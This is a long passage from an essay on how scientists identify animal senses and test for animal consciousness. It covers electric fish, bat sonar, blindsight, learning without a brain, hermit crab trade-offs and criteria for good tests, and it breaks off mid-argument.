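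The criteria can settle disputes about what an organ senses. The star-nosed mole has a ring of fleshy tentacles on its snout, and biologists had suggested that it used them to smell, to detect electricity or to touch. The American biologist Ken Catania showed that the tentacles' receptors and their wiring in the brain correspond to those of other moles' noses, which biologists agree are organs of touch.

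Gray objects that Keeley's criteria don't fully match the way scientists divide up the senses. Pit vipers are a hard case. Near their eyes they have pits that respond to infrared radiation, most strongly at wavelengths of about 10 micrometres. With these pits a viper can distinguish an object from its background when their temperatures differ by as little as 0.01°C, and snakes with covered eyes can still strike accurately. Vipers seem to have two senses if we count organs, but only one by the physical criterion, because infrared and visible light are the same kind of radiation, and the line between them is simply where human eyesight stops. The count doesn't affect what the viper can detect.

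None of Keeley's four criteria for a sense involves experience, so a biologist who shows that an organism has a new sense has not yet learned anything about whether it is conscious. Keeley even sees some reason to speak of senses in plants, and gives the flytrap's trigger hairs as an example.

### The electric sense, step by step

The electric fish *Gnathonemus petersii* meets each criterion. It produces the physical signal itself. According to *Information Is Where You Find It*, each pulse from the organ near its tail is weaker than one volt. *The Schnauzenorgan-response of Gnathonemus petersii* reports that a pulse lasts about 400 microseconds and that the fish emits 3 to 8 pulses a second at rest. The rate rises when the fish has something to examine. In a recognition task described in *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape*, the rate reached 70 pulses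 a second as the fish inspected an object and 80 as it swam past the object through a gate.

Objects change the field in different ways. A worm conducts electricity well, so it draws the field lines together and strengthens the pulse on the nearest patch of the fish's skin, while a stone conducts badly and weakens it. Thousands of receptors in the skin register these differences. Skeels and colleagues describe the receptors as densest on the head, especially above the mouth and on a movable chin that the fish uses to probe the riverbed. There are few on its sides and none on its tail.

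The receptors send their signals to a region of the hindbrain and then to the midbrain, which contains a map of the fish's electrically sensitive skin. Each time the brain triggers a pulse, it also sends a copy of the command signal to the areas that process electric signals. These areas can then cancel responses that the fish itself has caused and prepare for the signals that matter.

The classic behavioural experiment used a related African fish, *Gymnarchus niloticus*. Lissmann and Machin (1958), in *The Mechanism of Object Location in Gymnarchus niloticus and Similar Fish*, proposed that receptors pick up the pattern of voltage over the fish's skin, and that the fish uses this to locate objects that conduct better or worse than water. *A New Sense for Muddy Water* describes how they tested this with identical pots of porous earthenware, filled differently so that the fish could tell them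 apart only by their effect on this voltage pattern. The fish could tell a pot of aquarium water from one in which a quarter of the water was distilled, which conducts poorly. It could also tell a pot of aquarium water from one that also had a glass tube 2 mm across standing in it.

The experimenters then tested the fish with a pot of diluted water and a pot of undiluted water containing a glass tube. They chose the tube so that the two pots were electrically equivalent, and the fish could not tell them apart. This failure is the experiment's best evidence that the fish was using an electric sense. If it had been tasting the dilution or seeing the tube, it should have told this pair apart as easily as the others.

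Dedication is the easiest criterion to meet. The electric organ is modified muscle. Its pulses are too weak to stun anything, and the fish uses them to navigate, hunt and communicate. Fish in Africa and South America evolved such systems independently, both around 100 million years ago.

### How much of the experience can be recovered

These measurements also show the sense's limits. It reaches about one body length, and less for small prey. The fish has nothing like a lens to focus the electric image, so it is blurred, and *Spatial Acuity and Prey Detection in Weakly Electric Fish* reports that researchers generally consider the sense a rough one. Nearby objects distort each other's images, and a conducting object can act as a kind of mirror. Richards, in *Electric Sensation*, reports research on a South American species suggesting that the sense is more like touch than vision. The fish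 can also sense an object's electrical properties, which people can't detect by touch or vision, and use them to tell whether the object is alive.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who pioneered this way of describing an animal's world, observed that a tick drops from its branch when it detects butyric acid from a mammal's skin, but he deliberately did not ask how the acid smells to the tick. The philosopher Kathleen Akins thinks science might also reveal what such experiences are like. In *A bat without qualities?* (1993), she argues that nobody can tell in advance what science will reveal, in response to the suspicion that it could reveal the structure of an alien experience but would always leave out its "tone or shading".

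Akins tried this approach on bats in another 1993 essay, *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) thought the essay showed how misleading it was for Nagel to emphasize the private feel of experience. Much of what it is like to see consists of facts about information, such as that near things hide far ones and that distant things are indistinct. Researchers can find out whether anything similar is true of sonar. Dennett challenged Nagel to name one interesting subjective fact that this sort of work would not eventually establish.

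The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson replies in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* that hardly anyone disputes the modest version of this claim. Even someone who believes in immaterial souls can agree that monkeys' visual experience doesn't include infrared light, because monkeys don't detect it. Nagel himself hoped for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the structure of an experience in terms understandable to creatures who couldn't have it. One study of bats isn't enough to support the bolder claim that neuroscience will answer or dissolve the philosophical question.

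I think Akins is right that this can fill in much of Nagel's "schematic conception". If an electric fish has electrical experiences, for instance, they probably contain nothing like a distant horizon. But every such description applies only if the animal has experiences, and the range, the blur and the mirror effects would be exactly the same in a fish that felt nothing.

### A bat with nobody at the controls

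Akins also drew a more startling conclusion from the bat's brain, though she offered it tentatively. Allen-Hermanson sets out her argument roughly like this:

1. Simple control routines explain the bat's behaviour better than a unified representation of the objects around it.
2. An animal that works in this way is probably not conscious.
3. So the bat is probably not conscious.

She imagines a tiny pilot, the "wingflapper", inside the bat, reading dials that show a target's direction, its range and the bat's own speed. The pilot could fly the bat without thinking about moths. The pilot's decisions are so simple that an automatic control system could make them, so we need not suppose that anyone is reading the dials. Dennett compares the pilot to the workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant in the Second World War, who made all the right adjustments without knowing that they were enriching anything.

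Allen-Hermanson mainly attacks the first premise. If a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat keeps up its final rapid calls or goes back to its approach calls, apparently because it remembers what it was chasing. A rigid routine would require it to start the whole hunt again. In another experiment, bats changed their calls and flight paths when researchers put an obstacle in a familiar corridor, then gradually went back to normal, presumably after updating a map of the place. Akins had also paid little attention to bats' eyes. The little brown bat, *Myotis lucifugus*, can see moving stripes equivalent to objects about 4 mm wide. When partly deafened, it can use sight to avoid strings 2 mm thick in dim light.

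This evidence makes the first premise look weak. The second premise depends on a theory that ties consciousness to widely available representations. Allen-Hermanson finds this theory plausible but doesn't claim to have proved it. Without it, his evidence about moths and corridors would show only that bats are clever, not that they are conscious. The zoologist Donald Griffin pointed out that simple reflexes, such as sneezing, can be conscious in people.

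Even if Akins were right about sonar, this would show only that bats do not consciously experience it. A bat might consciously see a hedge while steering around it by echoes that it does not consciously hear. Allen-Hermanson doubts this but allows that it is possible. The same could be true of the electric fish, so evidence that the fish consciously sees would not show that it consciously senses electricity.

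### People who navigate by echo

Some blind people also use echoes and can say what it is like, but what they say is not always reliable. For a long time people called the ability to avoid obstacles without sight "facial vision", because many blind people felt a sort of pressure on the face as they came near a wall. In 1944 Michael Supa, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach, at Cornell University, asked blind people and blindfolded sighted people to walk towards an obstacle and stop before they hit it. Covering their faces made little difference, but they walked into the obstacle when their ears were blocked. The people who felt pressure on their faces had been detecting obstacles by hearing.

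Modern experts in human echolocation make sharp clicks with their tongues. In 2012 Santani Teng, Amrita Puri and David Whitney measured how precisely blind experts could locate objects by echo, asking them to judge whether one object was to the left or right of another. The best could detect an offset of about 1.2 degrees, comparable to bats in similar tasks.

A year earlier, Lore Thaler, Stephen Arnott and Melvyn Goodale had scanned the brains of two blind echolocators while they listened to recordings of clicks. The part of the cortex that sighted people use for vision was more active when the recordings contained echoes than when the researchers had removed the echoes. The hearing areas showed no such difference. This doesn't establish that echolocation feels like seeing, because a blind person's visual cortex may have taken on other work, and activity there need not produce anything like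 visual experience. Daniel Kish, an American who teaches echolocation, has compared it to seeing a dark scene by flashes of light, but he lost both eyes to cancer as a baby, so he can hardly be comparing it with remembered sight.

Nagel suggested that knowing what clicking is like might help someone imagine a bat's sonar. It is hard to say how much it would help, because a bat closing in on an insect may call more than a hundred times a second, far faster than anyone can click, and it processes the echoes with a brain adapted to the task. Two sensory systems could also be equally precise but feel quite different, or one of them could feel like nothing.

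Human echolocators provide evidence that a human brain can turn echoes into experience of space. But nobody doubted that these people were conscious, so their echolocation can't settle whether bats are conscious.

### Measuring how rich a sense is

People often treat an animal's remarkable senses as a reason to think it has a rich inner life. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) make this idea more precise in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* by defining perceptual richness as the level of detail with which an animal consciously perceives its surroundings in a given sense. An animal has no overall level of perceptual richness, because its experience may be rich in one sense and poor in another. Elephants, for example, probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed experiences of sight.

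Richness in one sense has at least three components:

- **Bandwidth** is how much the animal experiences at once.
- **Acuity** is how many just-noticeable differences it can pick up.
- **Categorisation power** is its ability to sort what it perceives into high-level categories.

A person looking through a cardboard tube has narrow bandwidth but normal acuity. Blurred vision might reduce acuity and leave bandwidth normal. If one species scores higher than another on all three components, its experience in that sense is richer. Otherwise there may be no sensible way to rank them, and Birch and colleagues suggest comparing the components separately. The electric sense would be awkward to rank against human sight because it covers a tiny volume of water but allows distinctions there that sight doesn't.

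Experimenters can measure acuity by training an animal to respond differently to two stimuli, then making the stimuli more alike until it can no longer tell them apart. The stimuli have to suit the species. A fish might do badly at telling photographs apart but very well at telling earthenware pots apart.

This definition is about detail in *conscious* perception, so anyone who says that a bat has perceptual richness has already assumed that the bat is conscious. Perceptual richness therefore cannot be evidence that an animal is conscious. The philosopher Walter Veit glosses the term in *The Explanandum* as "sensory richness", which is closer to what a discrimination test measures. Birch and colleagues say that researchers need some way to separate conscious from unconscious perception before they can measure richness rigorously.

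### Fine discrimination without experience

So we need to ask whether fine sensing, described without assuming any experience, makes consciousness more likely. Blindsight, which counted against Merker's midbrain theory, also seems to show that some discrimination happens without consciousness. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described D.B., a man who had lost part of his visual cortex in surgery and said he could see nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. When they asked him to guess, he could point to lights there and tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. He was astonished when they showed him his results.

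In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey gave a patient called G.Y. 200 trials in which he had to say whether a pattern had appeared in his blind area. He was right on 141 of them, or about 70 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. After each answer he bet a high or low sum of money on being right. Someone who knew he had seen the pattern should have bet high, but G.Y. did so on only 48 per cent of his correct answers. He lost money because he did much better than he realised.

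Blindsight can guide walking. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported in 2008 that a man known as T.N., whose strokes had destroyed the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain, walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any. Researchers have also produced something like blindsight in monkeys, and Birch and colleagues mention some evidence for similar conditions in human hearing and smell.

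Most researchers conclude that these patients have no conscious experience of what they detect in the blind area. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues instead that they may have faint, degraded experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing, much as someone unsure whether they heard a noise may say "no" when asked. The same caution could explain their low bets. If Phillips is right, blindsight isn't an example of perception without experience.

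Another problem with using blindsight here is that, even on the usual view, it is poor vision. G.Y. was wrong on nearly a third of the trials in a simple task, and people with blindsight generally do much worse in the blind part of their visual field than in the part where they see normally. So in humans, detailed vision seems to go with consciousness, while crude vision can occur without it. Someone who thinks a rich sense is evidence of consciousness could reasonably count this in their favour.

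Instruments are a better counterexample, because they can be precise and nearly everyone believes they are unconscious. A good thermal camera can show temperature differences of a few hundredths of a degree, close to what a pit viper can detect, across a whole scene at once. Gravitational-wave detectors register changes in length of less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. Sorting things into categories is not a sign of feeling either, since coin-counting machines do it. A viper, unlike a camera, is alive, and that may well matter to whether it is conscious. But if the argument relies on that difference, the viper's fine sense of heat adds little to it.

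### Putting the senses together

Unlike a camera, an animal has many senses and only one body, so it has to combine information from them before it can act. Birch and colleagues note that researchers have often linked this integration across senses to consciousness, though they add that integration may not strictly require consciousness. The link fits ordinary experience, since a person at dinner experiences the sight and smell of the soup together.

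The electric fish *Gnathonemus petersii* evidently combines its electric sense with vision in some way, and does not just switch between them. *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects* tested the fish on objects that it could both see and sense electrically. At short range the electric sense dominated, and the fish became worse at telling the objects apart by sight when the two senses conflicted. People show a similar bias, but towards vision, which is why a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy.

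But combining senses is not hard in itself. An ordinary phone combines readings from a compass, a gyroscope and an accelerometer to work out which way it is pointing. People also seem to combine some sights and sounds unconsciously. In 2014 Nathan Faivre and colleagues presented a written digit and a spoken digit so briefly or faintly that people noticed neither. Whether the digits matched still affected how people went on to judge whether a letter they saw matched one they heard.

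Faivre's team found that the effect disappeared in people who had not first practised the task with digits they could consciously perceive. Perhaps people need consciousness to learn a new way of combining their senses, but not to use it afterwards. If this is right, a fish that learned to link an unfamiliar sight with an unfamiliar electrical signal would be better evidence of consciousness than one with an exceptionally fine electric sense.

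## Which behaviour counts as evidence

A keen sense is weak evidence of consciousness by itself, but what an animal does with it might be stronger evidence. Several experiments cast doubt on the idea that more complex behaviour is better evidence, though most people would guess that it is. They would expect, for example, that a creature that can learn to avoid harm or find its way through a maze is more likely to be conscious than one that can't.

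### Learning without a brain

James Grau and his colleagues at Texas A&M University study rats whose spinal cords they have cut in the upper back, so that no nerve signals pass between the brain and the hind legs. In the apparatus described in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, the rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free and an electrode taped to one paw. When the leg hangs straight, the electrode touches salt water and completes a circuit, which triggers a shock to a leg muscle and makes the leg bend.

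Grau, Hudson and colleagues report in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (2024) that these rats gradually kept the leg bent for longer, which reduced the shocks they received. Rats in a second group received the same shocks at the same moments, whatever position their legs were in. Their legs jerked each time, but they did not learn to keep them bent. As little as six minutes of uncontrollable shocks stopped the cord from learning the task a day later, much like the "learned helplessness" that psychologists describe in intact animals.

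RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* describes a similar experiment on mice, whose spinal cords learned within 10 minutes and still showed the effect the next day. RIKEN writes that the cord associates "an unpleasant feeling" with the leg's position, but the experiment shows only that it associates the position with a shock.

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also learns to avoid harm. According to *Behavioral adaptations of Caenorhabditis elegans against pathogenic threats*, a harmful bacterium attracts the worm at first, but the worm starts to avoid it after 4 to 6 hours of exposure. In *Dissection of a sensorimotor circuit underlying pathogen aversion in C. elegans*, worms that had lived with the bacterium backed away from a drop of it, while worms that had never encountered it ignored the drop.

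Some cells can solve mazes without any neurons. Tweedy, Thomason and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing around corners*, put soil amoebae at the start of microscopic mazes evenly filled with an attractant, so at first nothing indicated the way out. But the amoebae break down the attractant as they move, which creates a gradient that they follow towards places with more attractant left. Fresh attractant keeps diffusing in from a reservoir at the exit, but a dead end has no such supply. By the time the amoebae reach a junction, much of the attractant in a short dead end has already diffused out towards them and been broken down, so most of them take the other path without exploring the dead end.

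The amoebae made almost no progress when the researchers used a similar attractant that the cells could not break down. The cells also made predictable mistakes. In the researchers' model, fewer than 10 per cent of cells entered dead ends shorter than 250 micrometres, but about 40 per cent entered dead ends longer than 600 micrometres. The team also built a "mirage", a short dead end leading to a small well of attractant, which drew real amoebae away from the true exit.

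Diffusion accounts for most of the amoebae's route-finding, though an observer who saw only their route might well credit them with foresight. A simple process in a complicated environment can produce complex behaviour, so the complexity of an organism's behaviour is a poor guide to the complexity of its internal processes.

Birch does not rule out that the spinal cord or the worm is conscious. But anyone who replies that these systems, or the amoeba, might be conscious has to accept the same for every system that learns to avoid harm or gets through a maze, and few people who cite complex behaviour as evidence want to accept that.

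Complex behaviour may make consciousness somewhat more likely without guaranteeing it. The animals that people are surest are conscious, such as chimpanzees and dogs, do behave in complex ways. But the strength of this evidence depends on how often creatures without consciousness would behave that way too, and "complex" covers too many behaviours for anyone to estimate that. Researchers do better to ask about particular abilities, starting with ones that people seem to lose when they are unaware of something.

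### Learning across a gap

In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played two sounds to volunteers who were watching a silent film. One sound predicted a puff of air to the eye and the other didn't. In some groups the predictive sound was still playing when the puff came, which psychologists call delay conditioning. In others there was a silent gap of up to a second before the puff, which is called trace conditioning. In both cases, someone who has learned the link blinks before the puff arrives.

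Afterwards, Clark and Squire asked the volunteers what they had noticed. People in the delay groups learned to blink whether or not they had worked out that one sound predicted the puff, but in the trace groups only those who had worked it out learned. Patients with amnesia learned normally in the delay version and failed in the trace version. In a follow-up the next year, people distracted by another task still learned in the delay version but not in the trace version.

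Birch reports that two later teams, in 2001 and 2004, confirmed the result for trace conditioning. In the 2001 experiment, however, awareness seemed to help with delay conditioning too. Some psychologists think that people need awareness for all learning of this kind. If they are right, trace conditioning would not be special in depending on awareness, and comparing it with delay conditioning would be less useful for testing animals.

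A test for animals also needs a different kind of unawareness from the one the volunteers showed. They presumably heard the sounds and felt the puffs, but some of them missed the relation between the two. The facilitation hypothesis is about consciously perceiving a stimulus, and a person can hear a sound without noticing what it predicts.

### Adapting to a reversal

Eoin Travers, Chris Frith and Nicholas Shea came closer to testing perception itself in 2018. They briefly showed people arrowheads pointing left or right, then a target on one side of the screen, and asked them to indicate which side it was on. In some trials they masked the arrowheads so that people did not consciously see them. The arrowheads biased people towards responding on the side they pointed to, whether or not people consciously saw them.

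But only people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned what the arrowheads currently predicted. When the experimenters reversed the rule, so that left-pointing arrowheads now came before targets on the right, these people adapted within a block of 100 trials. The others did not, and they also did not adjust when the arrowheads became less reliable, for example when the share of correct cues fell from 90 to 70 per cent.

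This result supports only a claim about speed. As Birch notes, people might still learn a reversal unconsciously over thousands of trials. So showing that an animal can eventually learn a reversal does not show that it has the ability linked to consciousness in the human experiment.

### Linking one sense to another

The evidence is weaker for learning across senses. Terry Palmer and Ashley Ramsey used the McGurk effect, in which the sight of a speaker's lips changes the syllable that people hear. The effect vanished when they kept people from consciously seeing the lips, by showing the lips to one eye and a flickering image to the other. But this experiment tested how people combine senses rather than how they learn, because the effect doesn't require them to learn anything new about lips during the session.

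Ryan Scott and colleagues tested learning more directly in 2018 and reported that people could link a sound with a picture even when they perceived both unconsciously. The sounds were spoken names, and Scott's team excluded volunteers who said they had heard a name. Birch is unconvinced because the team may not have excluded people who consciously heard a noise but could not tell that it was a name. Neither side has yet shown that it is right.

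### What unaware subjects can do

The human experiments suggest that some abilities depend on awareness. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, ask what organisms can do when they are probably not conscious. They consider plants and single-celled organisms; spinal cords cut off from the brain; mammals and birds whose cerebrum has been surgically removed; and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. They argue that any response these subjects show is a poor marker of consciousness.

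Their findings count against the simpler versions of these tests. Guinea pigs without a cerebrum have learned by trace conditioning, and so have sleeping people. People have also learned to link events across a gap when the first was too faint or brief for them to notice. Monkeys with blindsight learned that a light in the blind part of their visual field predicted juice. Cats without a cerebrum slowly learned that one tone predicted a shock and another didn't, then learned the reverse when the experimenters swapped the tones.

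Mason and Lavery suggest that a narrower ability might still count as evidence: learning *how long* the gap lasts, which may require working memory. Blindsight is a reason to take this suggestion seriously. When people with blindsight reach for an object straight away, they open their fingers to about the right width, even though they say they can't see it. If they have to wait two seconds, they can no longer do this. Perhaps consciousness helps people retain information after the stimulus has gone.

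Some of the subjects assumed to be unconscious may not be. If the midbrain is enough for consciousness, as Merker argues, an animal that has lost its cerebrum but kept its midbrain may still be conscious. A sleeping person may be dreaming, or may be briefly aware of a sound and then forget it. Mason and Lavery admit that they cannot be certain any of their groups is unconscious, and rely most on responses found in several of them. By that standard, there is strong evidence that ordinary conditioning does not require consciousness, since it occurs even in spinal cords. The evidence that trace conditioning does not require it is weaker, but good enough that nobody should treat trace conditioning alone as proof of consciousness.

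### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka propose a more demanding marker, which they call unlimited associative learning. They do not mean that an animal can learn literally anything. They mean that it can keep building new associations on old ones, so that what it might learn over its life is open-ended. They break this down into abilities that experimenters can test separately:

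- **Compound stimuli.** The animal learns about a combination as distinct from its parts. It might learn that a blue square means food, although blue things and squares on their own do not.
- **Novel stimuli and actions.** It can learn about things that had no built-in significance for it, and can learn actions that are not adjusted reflexes.
- **Second-order conditioning.** Having learned that a light predicts food, it can learn that a tone predicts the light, and then respond to the tone as a sign of food.
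- **Trace conditioning.** It can link events that are separated in time.
- **Flexible value.** It can quickly learn that something good has become bad, or the reverse.

Ginsburg and Jablonka base their argument on what such an animal would need inside it. It has to bind colour and shape together to learn about a blue square, and hold on to what has just happened to learn across a gap. To revalue the square, it needs some common way of rating things as good or bad, and the rating has to influence what it does next. According to Mason and Lavery, Ginsburg and Jablonka regard several of these features as hallmarks of consciousness. They reason that an animal that can do all five probably has the whole system that consciousness requires.

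The package rules out easy cases such as an amoeba in a maze, which is not learning about compounds, and a spinal cord that bends a leg, which is adjusting a movement it could already make. Grau and colleagues question how sharply adjusting an existing movement differs from learning a new one. They argue that supposedly neutral cues usually already have a slight tendency to produce the response, and that even a rat pressing a bar for food is building on existing habits. They accept that learning in the spinal cord is far more restricted than learning that relies on the brain's memory systems, but they see this as a difference of degree, which makes it hard to say exactly when learning becomes "unlimited".

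The package also depends on the theory behind it. Birch cites evidence that people need awareness for only two items on the list, trace conditioning and rapid reversal. The other items seem to need machinery that consciousness also needs, but a critic may doubt that anything with that machinery must have experiences. An animal that fails at one item may still be conscious. Ginsburg and Jablonka offer the package as a sign that consciousness is present, and a creature could have simple experiences but learn too poorly to show it.

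### Hermit crabs, shocks and shells

The tests so far measure learning, and an animal could pass them without any experience that feels good or bad. Researchers interested in sentience often look instead for motivational trade-offs, in which an animal weighs something it avoids against something it wants.

The best-known examples come from hermit crabs, which live in empty sea snail shells and switch when they find a better one. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs in top shells left more readily than crabs in flat periwinkle shells, which the species prefers. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) sum up this work and later experiments. Stronger shocks made crabs more likely to leave, and it took a higher voltage to drive them out if the shell was better or if they could smell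 a predator.

Crabs that had been shocked also behaved differently afterwards. They tended the place where they had received the shock and examined the shell, and for 24 hours they were more willing to investigate and choose other shells.

The crabs' behaviour fits neither of two predictions for a simple reflex. If leaving the shell were a simple reflex, a given voltage should drive a crab out regardless of what its shell was like or what the water smelled of, and the response should end soon after the shock. Rats without a cerebrum come close to the second prediction. They lick an injury and may even attack, but they go back to grooming once the painful stimulus stops.

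A reflex account would be stronger if it allowed reflexes to vary with an animal's state. Hunger makes rats without a cerebrum drink more sugar solution, and morphine weakens the tail-flick in rats whose spinal cords have been cut. But the crabs' decision depended on the quality of a shell and the smell of a predator, as well as the shock. That requires some central process to combine them, though it doesn't follow that the process feels like anything.

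When a barrier of copper or concentrated sugar separates a nematode from an odour that usually signals food, the worm is more likely to cross if the odour is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or it has not eaten for a few hours. In a similar trade-off, hungry worms put up with an unpleasant odour for longer, and researchers have traced that decision to a circuit of two kinds of sensory neuron and three kinds of neuron that connect them to movement. *Developing Valid Behavioral Indicators of Animal Pain* (2020) uses the worm to argue that many of the usual behavioural signs of pain are invalid.

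Brown and Birch think researchers should keep studying trade-offs despite the worm, but say which kind they have found. Some trade-offs only look like decisions. A parasitic wasp that lays eggs in caterpillars has to choose when to leave one patch of plants for another, and some species seem to follow a fixed rule based on how many caterpillars they have met. Michel Cabanac and colleagues found a trade-off at the other extreme in thirsty rats, which had to cross a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The experimenters varied the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. How much the rats drank changed smoothly with both, so the researchers could predict what the rats would do with a new combination. Cabanac thought the rats were converting cold and sweetness into a common currency of pleasure and displeasure.

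The crabs may have been making trade-offs in a common currency, a single scale for comparing different needs. But a common currency does not have to be conscious, and Brown and Birch know of no one who has tested whether people need consciousness to make trade-offs. The crab experiments are at best suggestive evidence that crabs feel pain, though they do refute the old view that crustaceans act only by fixed reflexes.

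### Dung's criteria for a good test

Trace conditioning has support from human experiments as a test of consciousness, but it looks possible without a cerebrum. Trade-offs, which involve weighing good against bad, have no such support. *Assessing tests of animal consciousness* (Dung, 2022) offers eight criteria for comparing tests and applies them to trade-offs. The table follows Dung's verdicts except in the last row, which relies on Brown and Birch.

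| What a good test has | Do motivational trade-offs have it? |
|---|---|
| The behaviour resembles human behaviour and is not a simple reflex | Yes |
| People need consciousness to behave this way | No direct evidence |
| The animal shows two contrasting patterns of behaviour, which match conscious and unconscious processing in people | No |
| The behaviour requires selective attention | Unclear |
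| The behaviour requires the animal to integrate many kinds of information | Apparently, but nobody knows how much is enough |
| The behaviour requires the animal to monitor its own mental states | No |
| Experimenters can use masking or a similar method to remove awareness while changing little else | Not in any obvious way |
| Success goes together with success on other tests | Unknown |

The first three criteria concern how close the behaviour is to something that consciousness does in people. Dung is strict about the second criterion. He points out that sleepwalkers have driven cars, so intuition can't tell us which human behaviour needs consciousness. If people can sometimes do something unconsciously, supposing that an animal does it consciously is no simpler than supposing that it does it unconsciously. This is a problem for Tye's rule that similar behaviour normally has the same cause,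 because the behaviour has two possible causes in people. Dung proposes looking for behaviour that people never show without consciousness, or never perform as quickly or accurately without it.

The next three come from theories of consciousness. Dung picks features that several rival theories treat as important, so that the test doesn't depend on any one of them being right. Archerfish, which shoot down insects with jets of water, can pick out a target that moves differently from everything around it just as fast when there are more distractors. People do the same when something "pops out" of a crowded scene, and Dung counts the archerfish result as good evidence of selective attention. Experimenters test whether an animal monitors its own uncertainty by letting it decline difficult questions and checking whether it declines the ones it would have got wrong. Critics say that an animal could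 learn to do this just by associating some stimuli with punishment.

The last two improve a test that already has some merit. Experimenters know how to mask a picture but have no obvious way to mask hunger or an electric shock.

Dung intends all eight criteria to identify evidence for consciousness. An animal might fail to meet one because it is not very intelligent, or because its way of life gives it no use for the ability. Failure is therefore weaker evidence against consciousness than success is for it.

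### Why several abilities are harder to explain away

Whatever ability a researcher chooses, a critic can say that the species being studied might use it unconsciously, even if people need consciousness for it. Engineers could probably build a machine with the same ability. Dung gives this objection little weight, because a sufficiently ingenious designer could make a machine pass almost any test, and because animals share an evolutionary history with people that machines lack. But the critic can cite the guinea pigs and the sleeping volunteers instead.

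Birch accepts that neither one ability nor a list of separate ones will persuade such a critic, so he looks for a cluster of abilities that appear and disappear together, both within one experiment and over longer periods. The abilities might develop at the same age and weaken together as the animal gets old. Species that have one might also tend to have the others.

If trace conditioning, rapid reversal and learning across senses all followed this pattern in an animal, the critic could no longer explain each by a separate unconscious mechanism, because we would not expect three unrelated mechanisms to fail together. The critic would need a single unconscious process that underlies all three and behaves just as consciousness seems to behave in people.

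Good working memory or general alertness could be such a process. Either would help with all three tasks, and an animal might have either without experiencing anything. The pattern therefore leaves the sceptic fewer options but doesn't rule them all out. It would be most persuasive if researchers showed that the animal was just as alert and remembered other things just as well when the abilities disappeared.

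The cases that Mason and Lavery collected look less damaging when the abilities are considered as a set. The guinea pigs passed one test and the cats passed another, but neither result shows that an animal without a cerebrum has the whole set, or that it would lose the set all at once. Finding the full pattern in such an animal would be a serious problem for Birch, or else a reason to reconsider what these animals experience. Dung makes much the same point about any supposedly unconscious subject that passes many tests that other such subjects fail.

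### Fitting the test to the creature

Researchers first used nearly all these tests on people, rats or monkeys, with sounds, pictures and gaps of about a second. The same procedure may measure something else in an organism that has other senses or responds at a different pace.

This could easily happen with the electric fish, which at its resting rate of 3 to 8 pulses a second gets a new electric image only every 125 to 333 milliseconds. Suppose the cue in a trace conditioning experiment were a 50-millisecond change in an object's conductivity, which would be long enough if the cue were a picture. Unless the fish sped up its pulses, the cue would fall entirely between them on 60 to 85 per cent of trials. The fish would probably learn very little, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it couldn't link events across a gap in time.

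The standard trade-off test for fish uses electric shocks. Dung describes an experiment in which goldfish made fewer attempts to feed in a part of the tank where they received shocks, and made more again as they got hungrier. An electric fish might avoid that part of the tank because the shocks hurt, but they could also swamp its electric sense, and it might be avoiding that instead. Heat would be a better choice. The hermit crab test would also need a new reward, since a fish has no use for a shell, but the same reasoning applies to anything the animal wants to different degrees.

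Tests of whether an animal can recognise with one sense what it has perceived with another need the most care. An experimenter should first find out which senses the animal ordinarily uses for the task, and then test those together. For a dolphin, those are echolocation and sight, not touch and sight.

A slower organism may need a longer gap in trace conditioning, because the first stimulus and its immediate effects should be over before the second begins. If a receptor goes on responding for ten seconds after a touch, a one-second gap turns the test into ordinary delay conditioning, and the organism could pass without remembering anything. Learning across a long gap doesn't prove the right kind of memory either. Mason and Lavery report that animals can learn to avoid a flavour even if they are anaesthetised between tasting it and becoming sick. For rapid reversal, it makes more sense to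 compare the number of trials an organism needs for the reversal with the number it needed to learn the original rule than to count minutes.

The maze experiments show that an observer can miss an ability by stopping too early. The amoebae took about two hours. Mouse cancer cells, which use a different attractant that spreads more slowly, made similarly accurate choices but took about two days, so anyone who stopped watching after an afternoon would have wrongly concluded that they can't solve mazes.

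An easier version of the task often shows that a test doesn't suit the animal. If an animal fails at trace conditioning, where a gap separates two stimuli, and also fails when the same stimuli overlap, it may not be detecting them or may not care about them. We then can't infer anything about consciousness from its failure across the gap. A test is also suspect if success depends entirely on which sense the experimenter uses, or if the animal can't physically make the response. Rats without a cerebrum did not learn to climb onto a platform to escape from a tank of water. That might be a limit on what they can learn, but animals in that condition do little of their own accord, so an experimenter has very little behaviour to reward.

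A test that doesn't fit an animal's senses can also produce false successes. If the animal still performs well after the experimenter removes the cue it is supposed to be using, it is using another. Lissmann and Machin used their electrically matched pots to check for this. If a spinal cord or an amoeba can pass a test, researchers need to make the test harder before using it on an organism whose consciousness is in doubt.

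## Telling conscious from unconscious perception without speech

A stronger kind of test looks for two patterns of behaviour rather than a particular ability. People show one pattern when they consciously perceive something and the other when it affects them without their noticing it. Crump and Birch (2021) give an example with words in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*. An experimenter shows people the word SPICE, then asks them to complete "SPI" with any word except the one they have just been shown. People who saw SPICE tend to write something else, such as SPIKE. If the word flashes by too briefly for them to see, it has the opposite effect, and they tend to write SPICE.

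Applied to an animal, the argument runs:

1. In people, a stimulus has one effect when they perceive it consciously and a different effect when they perceive it unconsciously. We know which is which because people can say what they saw.
2. An animal shows both effects, in much the same conditions.
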